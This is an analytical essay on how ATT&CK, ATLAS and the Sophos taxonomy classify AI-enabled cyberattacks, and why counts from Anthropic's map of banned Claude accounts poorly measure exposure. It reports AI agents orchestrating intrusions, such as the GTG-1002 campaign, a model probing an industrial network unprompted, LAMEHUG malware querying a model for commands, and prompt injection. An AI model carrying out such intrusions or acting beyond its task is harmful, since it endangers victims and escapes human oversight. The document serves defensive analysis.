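# ATT&amp;CK-style taxonomies of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and whether they can measure real-world exposure

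## ATT&amp;CK, AI-enabled attacks and the meaning of exposure

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the goals and methods of people who break into computer systems. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, maintains it and lets anyone use it for free. It works mainly as a shared vocabulary. If an analyst at a bank writes "T1566" in an incident report, someone at a hospital can look up the code and see that it means phishing. More than 80% of the North American organisations in a 2022 survey called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy, according to MITRE (2026), which does not name the firm that ran the survey. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 417 peer-reviewed papers on uses of ATT&CK, which range from responding to incidents to deciding which software flaws to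 fix first.

Since 2024, MITRE, AI companies and independent researchers have been extending this catalogue, and others like it, to cover attacks in which the attacker uses AI. This work has led to counts such as how many techniques the holder of a banned AI account tried, or how many stages of a simulated attack a model can finish. A security chief reading these numbers mostly wants to know how much trouble to expect. How useful they are for estimating that depends partly on what goes into the catalogue.

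### How the catalogue works

ATT&CK began as an aid to scoring an exercise. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the catalogue's design paper, recounts that in 2010 MITRE turned part of its own corporate network into a heavily monitored laboratory called FMX. One team imitated known attackers there while another tried to spot them, on the assumption that an intruder had already got in. To tell whether detection was improving, both teams needed a common list of what real attackers do. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. The list could serve as a measure inside FMX because the researchers staged the attacks and so knew what there was to find, whereas defenders of ordinary networks do not know this.

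The catalogue describes behaviour at four levels of detail. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one point of an attack, such as credential access, which means obtaining passwords and similar secrets. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this the "why". A technique is a way of reaching the goal, such as copying stored passwords out of an operating system, and a sub-technique specifies which store they are copied from. A procedure is what a particular attacker did on a particular machine, including the tools used. MITRE cites procedures as examples on the technique's page rather than giving them their own cells. Every technique has an ID made of the letter T and four digits, and a sub-technique adds a point and three more digits.

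The catalogue is called an attack matrix when it is laid out as a table, with tactics as column heads and techniques beneath them. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own matrices, but most people mean Enterprise, which covers office networks and cloud services. Version 20 of Enterprise, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A year earlier the figures were 14, 216 and 475, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The fifteenth tactic was added because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as the April edition of *Updates* (2026) announced, and not because attackers had adopted a new goal. An intruder who both hid and switched off an alarm would have counted for one tactic in March and two in May.

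The catalogue also has entries for attackers and their campaigns. A group is a named set of intruders that security firms or agencies track. MITRE defines a campaign as intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives, whether or not anyone knows who carried it out. Enterprise has 178 groups and 57 campaigns. A group's page lists the techniques the group has used, each of which should have a public source. Strom and colleagues advise against naming a culprit from techniques alone, because many groups share the same ones.

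### One intrusion, five tactics

Suppose someone wants to extort money from a mid-sized manufacturer. An accounts clerk gets an email that looks like a supplier's query and types a password into a fake login page. The tactic is Initial Access, which MITRE describes as trying to get into the victim's network, and the technique is Phishing (T1566). Logged in as the clerk, the intruder looks up which other accounts exist and which belong to administrators. The tactic is now Discovery, and the technique is Account Discovery (T1087). Next the intruder obtains an administrator's password (Credential Access) and uses it to get from the clerk's computer to the file server (Lateral Movement). Finally, the intruder copies the contracts and payroll files out of the network (Exfiltration) and sends a ransom note.

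The ATT&CK matrix does not preserve the attack chain, which is the whole sequence from picking the target to getting paid. MITRE points out that ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order and that an intrusion may skip some of them, whereas the Cyber Kill Chain, a coarser model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, has ordered phases. An incident recorded as five cells therefore loses its order, pace and failed attempts, so an intrusion that took two months can look the same as one that took an afternoon. This loss can be serious when attackers use AI. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave its highest risk score to a spying campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers had used only about as many techniques as those in its medium-risk cases. They stood out because they used an AI agent to link the stages of the attack.

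Sorting an act into a cell also requires a judgement about its purpose. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder who deletes files. The deletion belongs with the techniques for removing traces if the intruder wants to avoid detection, but under Data Destruction, in another column, if the aim is damage. The entry in the victim's logs may be the same in both cases.

### What counts as evidence

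MITRE requires ATT&CK entries to be based on observed attacks, and it accepts no leaked or classified material as a source for what it records about attackers. Strom and colleagues trace most of the content to public incident reports. They also tell analysts to assume a technique only if the report states it or the incident could not have happened without it.

ATT&CK's rule for including techniques is looser than the statement in MITRE's *Get Started*, written for beginners, that the matrix "only documents observed real-world behaviors". The design paper lists four grades of evidence. The highest is public reporting of real use, followed by use reported only in non-public sources, and then use that is likely but unreported. The lowest grade covers methods that red teams (testers who attack with the owner's permission) have published but that no attacker is known to have used. MITRE decides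 whether to include these methods based on how useful they would be and how likely attackers are to adopt them. This exception is defensible because attackers do adopt published research, often quickly. However, it makes a technique's presence in the matrix strong but not conclusive evidence that an attacker has used it.

A behaviour's absence from ATT&CK is much weaker evidence about real-world use than its presence. Most incidents that defenders discover never become public, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge, and ATT&CK has no cell for a behaviour that nobody has described. The evidence rule also sets no minimum frequency, so a method that one group used once can have an entry the same size as that of a method intruders use every day.

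### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

Give the intruder at the manufacturer an AI model. The intruder could have it draft the email in the supplier's manner, pick out the administrators from a long list of accounts and write the small programs that the later steps need. This is now an AI-enabled attack, and all five labels stay as they were, because tactics and techniques describe what the attacker is after and how, whoever or whatever does the work. (MITRE has begun to add entries for the use of AI itself, some of them in version 20.)

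A real case looks much the same. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, reports that an unidentified attacker used commercial AI between December 2025 and February 2026 to compromise 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility. The attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to support reconnaissance, tool development, attacks on credentials and movement inside the networks, as summarised in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. ATT&CK had tactics for all of these activities long before the attack. Dragos was struck that the model identified a neighbouring network of industrial controls without being prompted. A mark under ATT&CK's Discovery tactic would record that act, but not that it was unprompted.

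In an attack on an AI system, by contrast, the AI belongs to the victim. MITRE (2023) cites a case in which attackers defeated a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of over $77 million. The defences therefore differ, and NIST, the American standards institute, treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate focus areas in its draft Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025.

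MITRE built ATLAS, the sister catalogue to ATT&CK, mainly for attacks on AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes its subject as adversary behaviour "targeting AI-enabled systems". This wording can confuse newcomers, because "AI-enabled" here describes the target, while in "AI-enabled attack" it describes the attacker's tools. The column headings show the focus on AI targets more clearly. Initial Access means getting into a network in ATT&CK, but gaining access to the AI system in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). Some attacks belong in both catalogues, such as using an AI model to break into another company's chatbot.

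### Names, counts and scores

ATT&CK and ATLAS are taxonomies, or sets of names for behaviour. Sorting incidents under those names produces a dataset, which contains counts of behaviour that somebody saw. A benchmark is a test that produces scores. Taxonomies, datasets and benchmarks are easy to confuse because they can all use the same matrix and IDs.

The hypothetical headline "AI covers 80% of ATT&CK" could describe three different findings. A panel of experts may have imagined a use for AI in 80% of the techniques. An AI company may have found 80% of them at least once in the logs of accounts it had banned, a count that gives a technique one person tried once the same weight as one a thousand people rely on. Or a model may have passed laboratory tests for 80% of them, with nobody defending.

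MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* warns against using the reports behind ATT&CK as raw data on how common techniques are. These reports cover new techniques more than routine ones, and each draws on only a partial view of attacks. A few prolific publishers supply much of the material, some kinds of victim are more likely to report than others, and analysts write down the techniques that come to mind. To address this, MITRE collected direct sightings, meaning cases in which an investigation showed that an attacker had used a technique against a victim.

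The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE body that does research with member companies, extended the idea by analysing a dataset of over a million security events spanning 26 months. The Center openly acknowledges the dataset's limits. Machines generated most of the events, and no person checked them. When an intruder with a valid account runs a program using PowerShell, a standard Windows tool, one analyst may file the event under PowerShell and another under Valid Accounts. The data also cover only what contributors found, so a technique may rise in the ranking because attackers use it more or because defenders have become better at detecting it.

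*Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, by the research firm Cyentia, pooled 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics from 2022 and 2023. Of the techniques and sub-techniques that ATT&CK names, 36% and 85% respectively appeared in none of the sources. Cyentia treats this as a gap in visibility. At MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary said that attackers mostly use the same small set of techniques and have done so for years, which would be another explanation. Both are probably right in part. A technique may be missing from the data because nobody uses it or because nobody looks for it, and more counting by the same observers will not show which.

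A capability benchmark tests what an AI model can do on a fixed set of tasks under set conditions. Its scores pose a different problem, because the designers choose the tasks and so decide what 100% means. A model that solves 30 of 40 tasks scores 75% whether real attackers face such tasks daily or never. The score describes the model's performance under test conditions and doesn't take any particular victim into account.

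### Exposure

An organisation's exposure is the harm it should expect from attacks over a set period, given its defences. This is close to one of the two definitions in NIST's glossary entry *Exposure*, which is the combination of likelihood and impact for a risk. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) starts from scenarios that describe what could happen to a particular asset, how likely it is and how it would affect the enterprise.

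A second manufacturer might have the same software and the same sort of clerk as the first, but require a physical key as well as a password at every login and keep payroll on a separate network. The same email may reach both clerks, but the two firms' exposure is very different. That difference doesn't appear in the matrix, because every name in it applies equally to both firms. It doesn't appear in counts of attacks on their industry, which cover both, or in the benchmark score of the AI model that wrote the email, which is the same whichever firm receives it.

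Coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques that a firm's tools can detect, does vary from firm to firm. Defenders often display it as a matrix with green boxes. MITRE discourages reading much into it, and a firm could raise its coverage considerably without becoming any harder to attack. A box can turn green when the firm can detect only one of the many ways to carry out a technique. Some techniques are hardly worth an alarm. Strom and colleagues mention an everyday command for checking network settings, which is in the catalogue because intruders run it, although administrators run it all the time.

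A count or a score can represent the danger an organisation faces only if someone connects it to how often attackers try such methods against similar organisations, how often they get past the organisation's defences, and how much damage they do. The natural place to look for that connection is telemetry, the records collected from systems in real use, but different parties hold different parts of it. An AI company's logs show what a user asked a model, but seldom whether a break-in followed. The victim's network logs may show the break-in, but usually not whether the intruder used AI.

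## How attack matrices are extended to cover AI

Researchers were sorting the possible uses of AI by stage of attack before ATT&CK had an entry for AI. In the 2021 survey *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues drew on the literature to list 33 things AI could do for an attacker. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, similarly examined how generative AI could be used in each phase of an attack. Both works are about what AI could do. MITRE had a harder job because ATT&CK is supposed to rest mainly on what attackers have done, and because security teams have built its IDs into their software and have to fix that software when the IDs change.

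### Five places to put AI

The intruder at the manufacturer had a model pick the administrators out of a long list of accounts. MITRE could record this as another example under Account Discovery without changing the matrix, as it did for GTG-1002, the AI-run spying operation that Anthropic disrupted. MITRE lists Account Discovery among that operation's techniques and mentions AI only in a note beside it, which records that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find the privileged accounts.

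A new technique gives a behaviour its own cell and ID in the matrix. Query Public AI Services (T1682), for instance, covers attackers who ask a chatbot about a target. A campaign entry describes a whole operation and adds no cell. MITRE calls its entry for GTG-1002 the Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062), so anyone browsing the list of campaigns can see that AI was involved.

MITRE could also create a category that applies to any step of an attack, regardless of tactic. ATT&CK doesn't appear to have one, but *A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the British security company Sophos, includes the label "AI-orchestrated", which works this way. Finally, a designer can build a separate matrix, as MITRE did with ATLAS. Its entry *Data from AI Services* covers an intruder who collects a company's sensitive information through the company's own AI services.

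The way a matrix is extended to cover AI affects how incidents are counted. If AI use is recorded as an example under an existing technique, a count of technique IDs doesn't show that AI was involved. A new technique does appear in the count, but some of its incidents would previously have been counted under older techniques. A cross-cutting label leaves the technique count unchanged and adds a separate count for the label.

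### ATT&CK's AI entries from 2024 to 2026

MITRE's first AI entry in ATT&CK, a sub-technique called Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), covers obtaining AI tools. It falls under the technique Obtain Capabilities, alongside sub-techniques for acquiring malware, exploits and digital certificates. The technique is part of the Resource Development tactic, which covers an attacker's preparations. Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of ATT&CK's text, dates the entry to 11 March 2024.

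The examples listed under T1588.007, the ID for obtaining AI, now go beyond its definition. A group called Contagious Interview appears to have made images and other content with AI, which is preparation for an attack. APT28, a Russian state group, deployed malware called LAMEHUG that can query a language model for commands once it is inside the victim's network. The list also includes a data-destroying program called LazyWiper, because nonsensical comments in its code suggested that a language model had written it. A count of T1588.007 therefore combines behaviour from different stages of an attack, based on evidence of different strength.

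Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, came closer to describing how attackers use AI. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) belongs to the Reconnaissance tactic and covers the use of AI services to choose targets, study an organisation's structure or find a believable pretext for contacting someone. Its two examples are the North Korean group Kimsuky, which used language models to identify think tanks and experts worth targeting, and the Iranian group APT42, which used them to search for official email addresses. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) covers making text, sound, pictures or video for purposes such as fraud and impersonation. It has two sub-techniques, one for written and one for audio-visual content. Malicious code is classified under Develop Capabilities instead.

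MITRE can add a technique to ATT&CK long after the behaviour it describes becomes public. The Kimsuky example comes from a Microsoft report of 14 February 2024. According to the references in *Techniques*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's log of changes to ATT&CK, MITRE retrieved that report on 11 March 2024. It created the sub-technique for obtaining AI the same day, but did not add Query Public AI Services until 25 March 2026. Dating the behaviour by that entry would therefore place it two years after it became public.

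MITRE usually classifies what attackers do, not the tools they use, and Generate Content is the clearest example. The technique is the same whether the attacker writes the material, pays someone else to write it or has an AI tool produce it. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) describes ATT&CK as "tracking the behavior, not the tool", and Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes it similarly. This suits defenders, who have to deal with a forged invoice however it was produced, but it means the technique can't be used to count uses of AI. Under written content, MITRE lists both the attacker in the Mexican government breach, who had Claude Code forge tax certificates, and the group APT-C-36, which imitated official notices, though its entry for APT-C-36 doesn't mention AI.

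Query Public AI Services breaks with this practice. MITRE distinguishes it from Search Open Websites/Domains, the technique for looking things up directly. Finding a finance director's name with a search engine therefore falls under one technique ID, and asking a chatbot for the same name falls under another. MITRE does note a difference in its definition, that AI services can combine and analyse public information at scale, but the boundary is hard to draw when search engines show AI-written answers above their links.

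Version 19 also added a campaign entry for GTG-1002. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them familiar ones such as scanning a network or logging in with stolen passwords. None of the 26 is for orchestration, which is described only in the notes. Under Automated Collection, MITRE notes that the agent gathered data without human direction. Under a sub-technique for compromising servers, it mentions the coordination of several tools at once and the record that let the operation continue from one session to the next. A program that extracts only the IDs will therefore miss how the operation ran, though a person can work it out from the notes.

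The list of IDs is open to question, because two careful classifications of one operation can evidently differ by several cells. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis, lists 30 techniques for the operation. They include remote login and the exploitation of remote services, two ways of moving between machines. MITRE's list includes neither, although its summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement. The lists probably differ because Anthropic has the logs, while MITRE works mainly from published reports.

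In October 2026, ATT&CK version 20 added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", along with a campaign entry for the Mexican breach. The Enterprise matrix gained five techniques and four sub-techniques compared with the April release. In the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees also counts nine additions, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. A Japanese news report, 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also lists prompt injection, along with extracting data through AI agents and stealing the separate passwords that some apps use.

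Prompt injection is an attack on AI, so ATT&CK now overlaps more with ATLAS. Version 19 mentioned prompt injection only in passing, in an entry about invisible characters. As far as these accounts show, ATT&CK has not made a similar change for orchestration. Neither AI addition in the Japanese report covers it, and MITRE's page for GTG-1002, where an orchestration technique would fit best, doesn't list one.

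### ATLAS and the Sophos taxonomy

ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025, according to Sophos, and has grown since. Its structure is close enough to ATT&CK's for an analyst to move between them. For example, in the 2026 data, MITRE links ATLAS's Reconnaissance tactic to the ATT&CK tactic of the same name. The latest expansion added techniques, mitigations, case studies and a filter for technique maturity, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*.

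Defenders can also use the expanded labels to plan tests of their own systems. Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) describes playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The team wrote them so that users can choose which model to test, and plans to connect them to Caldera, MITRE's software for rehearsing attacks. A company that finds its chatbot in an ATLAS case study should be able to try a version of the attack on itself.

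Some ATLAS entries cover attackers' own use of AI. MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands* covers using a language model to produce commands during an attack. Its example is LAMEHUG, the malware that ATT&CK lists under obtaining AI. According to the entry, such commands may be harder to detect because they keep changing.

Sophos starts from the question of whose AI it is. One half of its taxonomy is for malicious use of AI and the other for malicious targeting of AI. The first half has three grades, which depend on how much the AI does by itself:

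- In an AI-generated attack, a model produces something such as a script, a fake website or an email, and a person takes over from there.
- In an AI-augmented attack, a model contributes while the attack is running. LAMEHUG belongs here, as does voice cloning during a phone call.
- In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. GTG-1002 is Sophos' fullest example.

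The half on targeting AI ranges from programming agents that install a tampered software package to attempts to extract a model's training data. Sophos draws on incidents and its own research, but also includes attacks that it only considers realistic. One is malware that carries its own language model, which Sophos labels as theoretical as far as it knows. Counting Sophos' categories would therefore be an even worse guide to what attackers do than counting ATT&CK's techniques.

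Sophos intends its labels for the first minutes of an incident, when a team needs to know roughly what it is facing, and suggests using ATLAS afterwards for the details. The main split helps the team choose a response. A fraudulent email that a model wrote calls for the usual defenses against email fraud, while a programming agent that installs a tampered package calls for limits on what the agent may do. Sophos points out that a headline such as "AI-related incidents are up 300%" is meaningless if it counts both kinds together.

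The categories overlap in practice. Sophos classifies the Mexican breach as "AI-generated" because the attacker had models write scripts and tools, but it also classifies some aspects of the breach as "AI-orchestrated". It puts hijacking someone's AI workflow to spread malicious content under "use of AI", although the workflow is also a target. Anyone calculating percentages from this taxonomy would first have to decide whether an incident can have several labels, and which one counts.

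The three catalogues can be compared on a single case, the LAMEHUG malware. ATT&CK's AI sub-technique lists it as an example of obtaining a tool, and the detection advice is to look for related behaviour such as phishing. ATLAS includes a warning that the commands vary. Sophos identifies the malware's outbound traffic to AI services as one of the few reliable signs. Sophos also reports that Ukraine's computer emergency team linked the malware to APT28 with moderate confidence, while MITRE's example omits the confidence level. For a defender dealing with LAMEHUG, the Sophos label is the most helpful of the three, mainly because it describes what the AI was doing at the time.

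### Whether orchestration needs its own category

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK leaves out the behaviour that makes some attackers especially dangerous. Every action they recorded in the banned accounts fitted an existing category, but they found no ID for an agent that links the stages of an attack, decides in real time where to go next or acts with no human involved. They propose "new cross-cutting categories" for such behaviour and report that Anthropic is in talks with MITRE about how ATT&CK could change. Sophos agrees that the gap exists and cites their analysis.

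The main argument against adding separate cells for AI tools is that MITRE classifies behaviour. Tools change quickly, and a catalogue with a cell for each would soon be out of date. D3 Security adds that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but that defenders need to detect the underlying behaviour.

I think this is a good argument against labelling every email that a chatbot wrote, but it doesn't settle the question of orchestration, which is arguably a behaviour. Attackers choose their next step based on what the last one turned up, and human teams with good scripts do this too. The difficulty is more with ATT&CK's layout, which places each technique under the tactic it serves, while orchestration serves all of them. If MITRE put orchestration in every column, one agent could be counted up to 15 times, but in a single column it would look like one more step.

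A fairer test of either position is what a defender could do with the label, and MITRE's own AI techniques do rather badly on it. MITRE concedes that preventive controls can't easily stop the activity covered by Query Public AI Services and Generate Content, much of which the target never sees. The labels are still of some use to analysts who study a group's habits or exchange reports, but they give the manufacturer's security team almost nothing to change.

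An orchestration label could be more useful. Sophos observes that AI-orchestrated attacks shorten the time between reconnaissance and action, and that models don't need breaks. A team that expected such an attack might let its software isolate a suspicious machine without waiting for an analyst to look at the alert in the morning. Sophos doesn't suggest this. Under "Mitigations", it says that existing protections still work against AI-generated attacks and lists signs that may give away AI-augmented ones. For AI-orchestrated attacks, it warns only that they are rare but pose a significant risk.

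Someone also has to be able to apply the label. A victim who sees a quick succession of logins and searches may have to guess whether an agent, a script or several people were behind it, while the AI provider can see what the agent is doing. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is already developing ways to detect multistep autonomous execution and similar patterns. It can do this without waiting for an ATT&CK ID. The proposed categories would therefore help AI companies compare findings sooner than they would help victims. They would help victims more if MITRE defined them by evidence in victims' logs, such as the pace and order of the steps. This would also fit MITRE's practice of defining techniques independently of the tool used.

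Some of what Anthropic wants can be recorded outside the matrix. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains Attack Flow, now in its fourth version, which defenders use to turn the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence. This restores the order of events, which a list of cells loses. To capture orchestration, analysts would also have to note who or what chose each step, perhaps using grades like Sophos'. Such a note seems better than new cells because it would leave the existing counts unchanged, and analysts could leave it blank if they couldn't tell whether an agent was involved.

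### How new versions break old comparisons

MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and tools built on it usually stay tied to the version that was current when they were made, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025). The Center's ATT&CK Sync website shows what changed between any two versions. Most changes are small, but the split of Defense Evasion in version 19 was large and affected a category that analysts of AI-enabled attacks rely on heavily.

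The two new tactics are more useful to defenders than the old one because they call for different responses. Stealth covers intruders who blend in with normal activity while the defences keep running, and Defense Impairment covers intruders who disable or damage the defences. D3 Security recommends further investigation for a Stealth alert but immediate containment for a Defense Impairment alert.

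The changes are worse for anyone with an old dataset, partly because Stealth now has the ID that used to belong to Defense Evasion, TA0005. A program that searches for TA0005 will still run without an error, but it now finds a narrower set of behaviour. A chart of TA0005 over time could therefore show a fall in May 2026 even if attackers did nothing differently. D3 Security describes the following changes, among others.

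| Label before version 19 | Label since version 19 | What a search for the old ID finds in new data |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Stealth (TA0005) and Defense Impairment (TA0112) | Stealth only |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Nothing |
| The firewall sub-technique of Impair Defenses (T1562.004) | A separate technique (T1686) | Nothing |
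| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T1211) | Exploitation for Stealth (T1211) and Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) | Cases of hiding only |

MITRE published a conversion list, which works well for mergers. A program can replace T1562.001 with T1685 wherever it occurs. When a technique was split, a person has to choose the new ID, because the old one doesn't show which applies. D3 Security advises deciding, for each detection rule labeled T1211, whether the attacker's aim was to hide or to break something. Old incident records may not have enough detail to decide this.

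Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much information can be lost when a tactic is split. Guru and colleagues used version 18 and found Defense Evasion in 84.4% of their accounts. At least 64.7% of accounts would now count for Stealth, because they included Obfuscated Files or Information, which is now a Stealth technique. At least 54.9% would count for Defense Impairment, because they included Impair Defenses, and MITRE moved all parts of that technique to Defense Impairment. Neither share can be much above 84.4%, and at least 35.2% of accounts (64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4) must count for both. If next year's study found Defense Impairment in 70% of accounts, these totals wouldn't show whether the tactic had become more or less common.

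The analyst could instead recombine the two new tactics, counting each account once, and compare the result with the old Defense Evasion figure. This is the safest comparison available, but it is only approximate because MITRE moved a few techniques to other tactics, such as Lateral Movement and Execution.

Defenders have the same trouble with their own records. Users of Elastic's security software can now choose only version 19 labels when they create or edit a custom rule, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*. Firms must remap their older custom rules to keep their coverage charts accurate. A change in a chart's colours in the summer of 2026 may therefore reflect either better defences or just relabelling.

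New techniques cause a different problem, which matters more for measuring the use of AI. Analysts couldn't record Query Public AI Services before MITRE created it in March 2026. As they get used to the label, its count will probably rise even if attackers query chatbots no more than before, and this will look like a surge in AI-enabled reconnaissance. Applying new labels to old cases reduces the distortion. MITRE did this with GTG-1002, a September 2025 operation whose entry includes Generate Content, a technique MITRE created six months later. But relabelling requires a description of what the attacker did, so a list of technique IDs isn't enough. Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity before assigning any IDs, so it could classify the same accounts again under version 20.

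## Anthropic's map of banned accounts and its risk score

Anthropic wrote those summaries for the LLM ATT&CK Navigator, an interactive map published in June 2026. The map shows which ATT&CK techniques people used Claude for before Anthropic banned their accounts, and each account has a risk score from 0 to 100. Several hundred real cases sorted by one set of rules are more useful than a list of things AI might do. But the cases went through several rounds of selection and interpretation before they became percentages, and each round affects what the percentages mean.

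### From a banned account to a technique ID

Guru and colleagues started with accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. The team kept the 832 accounts with enough detail to show which techniques the holder had used Claude for. They don't say how many accounts they started with, so readers can't tell what share of the misuse that Anthropic caught is on the map.

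Keeping only the detailed cases probably raises the technique counts, because an account that ran for weeks leaves more to classify than one Anthropic closed after two requests. The typical account on the map therefore belongs to someone who had made fair progress before Anthropic closed it.

The team then identified the techniques in each summary and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. A hypothetical summary might describe someone who had Claude write a program that collects saved passwords and disguises itself from antivirus software. That program would probably count as malware development, credential theft and file hiding, so a person who wanted a single tool would appear on the map with three techniques under three tactics.

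The team recorded 13,873 observations, 99% of them from the Enterprise matrix and the rest from the Mobile matrix. They cover all 14 tactics and 482 different entries, which Guru and colleagues call "sub-techniques" in one place and "techniques" in another. The entries are almost certainly a mixture of both, since Enterprise had only 475 sub-techniques in version 18. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques, which suggests that the team counted each technique once per account, however often the holder used it. If so, someone who asked for one phishing email counts the same as someone who had Claude write them every day for months.

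The analysis also treats each account as one actor, although an attacker can use several accounts or someone else's. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company banned several accounts when it shut down the GTG-1002 spying operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes a program uses to log in to an AI service. One attacker may therefore appear on the map as several accounts, or be missing from it because the traffic seemed to come from a legitimate customer.

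Anthropic shared 11 months of this data, covering 793 actors, with the telecoms company Verizon for its yearly review of security breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that the actors recorded as using a technique include both those who had Claude write code for it and those who had Claude carry it out as an agent. Data from Local System, a technique for collecting files from a compromised machine, appears in 55.9% of the 832 accounts, or about 465. Some of these people may have ended up with code that never reached a victim, so the figure isn't a count of thefts.

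### What people used Claude for

Most of the banned actors used Claude to prepare for attacks. Guru and colleagues found malware development in 560 of the 832 accounts but lateral movement between machines in only 54. Fewer than 12 actors used Claude for remote services, the ordinary tools for logging in to another computer. Attacks on cloud systems were also less common than the team expected, given their role in real intrusions.

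| Finding | Figure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Any Defense Evasion technique | 84.4% | 832 accounts |
| Used Claude Code | 80% | 832 accounts |
| Malware Development | 560 (67.3%) | 832 accounts |
| Lateral Movement | 54 (6.5%) | 832 accounts |
| Lateral Movement | 0.7% | 13,873 observations |
| Different techniques per account | Median of 16 | 832 accounts |
| Medium risk or higher | 33.5%, then 56.1% | Accounts in each half-year, number not given |
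| Account Discovery | Up 8.9% | "Occurrences", number not given |

Lateral Movement makes up a much smaller share of observations than of accounts. Guru and colleagues report Defense Evasion in 84.4% of accounts and, shortly afterwards, give Lateral Movement as 0.7% of observations. Defense Evasion is 13 times as common as Lateral Movement when both are counted by accounts, but comparing the two reported percentages would make it seem about 120 times as common. Defense Evasion also has more techniques that could be observed, with 64 across the Enterprise and mobile matrices, of which the team observed 32.

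The team infers that attackers rely on models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if attackers used AI equally at every stage, because many people who write malware never get into a network, and many who get in never reach a second machine. Showing that attackers prefer AI for preparation would require comparing the 54 accounts with the number of these people who moved through a network at all, with or without Claude, which Anthropic's logs don't record.

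### What changed between the half-years

The most quoted result is that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. This is an increase of 22.6 percentage points, or about 67% in relative terms, which the team rounds to a factor of 1.7.

The changes in individual techniques are harder to interpret, because Guru and colleagues don't say whether their figures are relative changes or percentage points. They report that "occurrences" of Account Discovery rose by 8.9% and those of Automated Exfiltration, in which software automatically sends stolen data out of a network, by 6.2%. Develop Capabilities, the technique that includes malware development, fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%. The wording suggests relative changes in the number of occurrences. Automated Exfiltration almost certainly didn't gain 6.2 percentage points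 as a share of all observations, because the whole Exfiltration tactic makes up only 2.8% of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 400 accounts involved Account Discovery in the first half-year and 109 of 432 did in the second. Occurrences would be up by 9%, but the share of accounts would have risen only from 25% to 25.2%. If the published figure instead meant percentage points, the share would have risen from 25% to almost 34%. Without the number of accounts in each half-year, readers can't tell a real change in habits from a slightly larger batch of bans.

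Part of the finding holds without that number. If the figures are relative changes in counts, the size of the batch cancels out when one technique is compared with another. Account Discovery grew by about 19% relative to phishing (1.089 divided by 0.914) and by about 24% relative to Develop Capabilities. Attackers therefore seem to have shifted modestly towards techniques used inside a network.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) takes this as a sign that attackers are applying AI deeper in the attack. It may be right, but an attacker who hasn't yet broken in anywhere can also ask AI to write malware that looks up accounts and sends out data. In that case, a rise in these techniques would mean that people were asking for more ambitious malware. Unlike a count of technique IDs, the summaries describe what each account did, so they should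 show which of the two happened.

The shift in techniques also seems too small to explain the jump in risk by itself. The median was 16 techniques in both half-years, and the team says the most common techniques and their frequencies changed little. The rest of the rise must therefore have come from other parts of the score, or from a small change that moved many accounts past a threshold.

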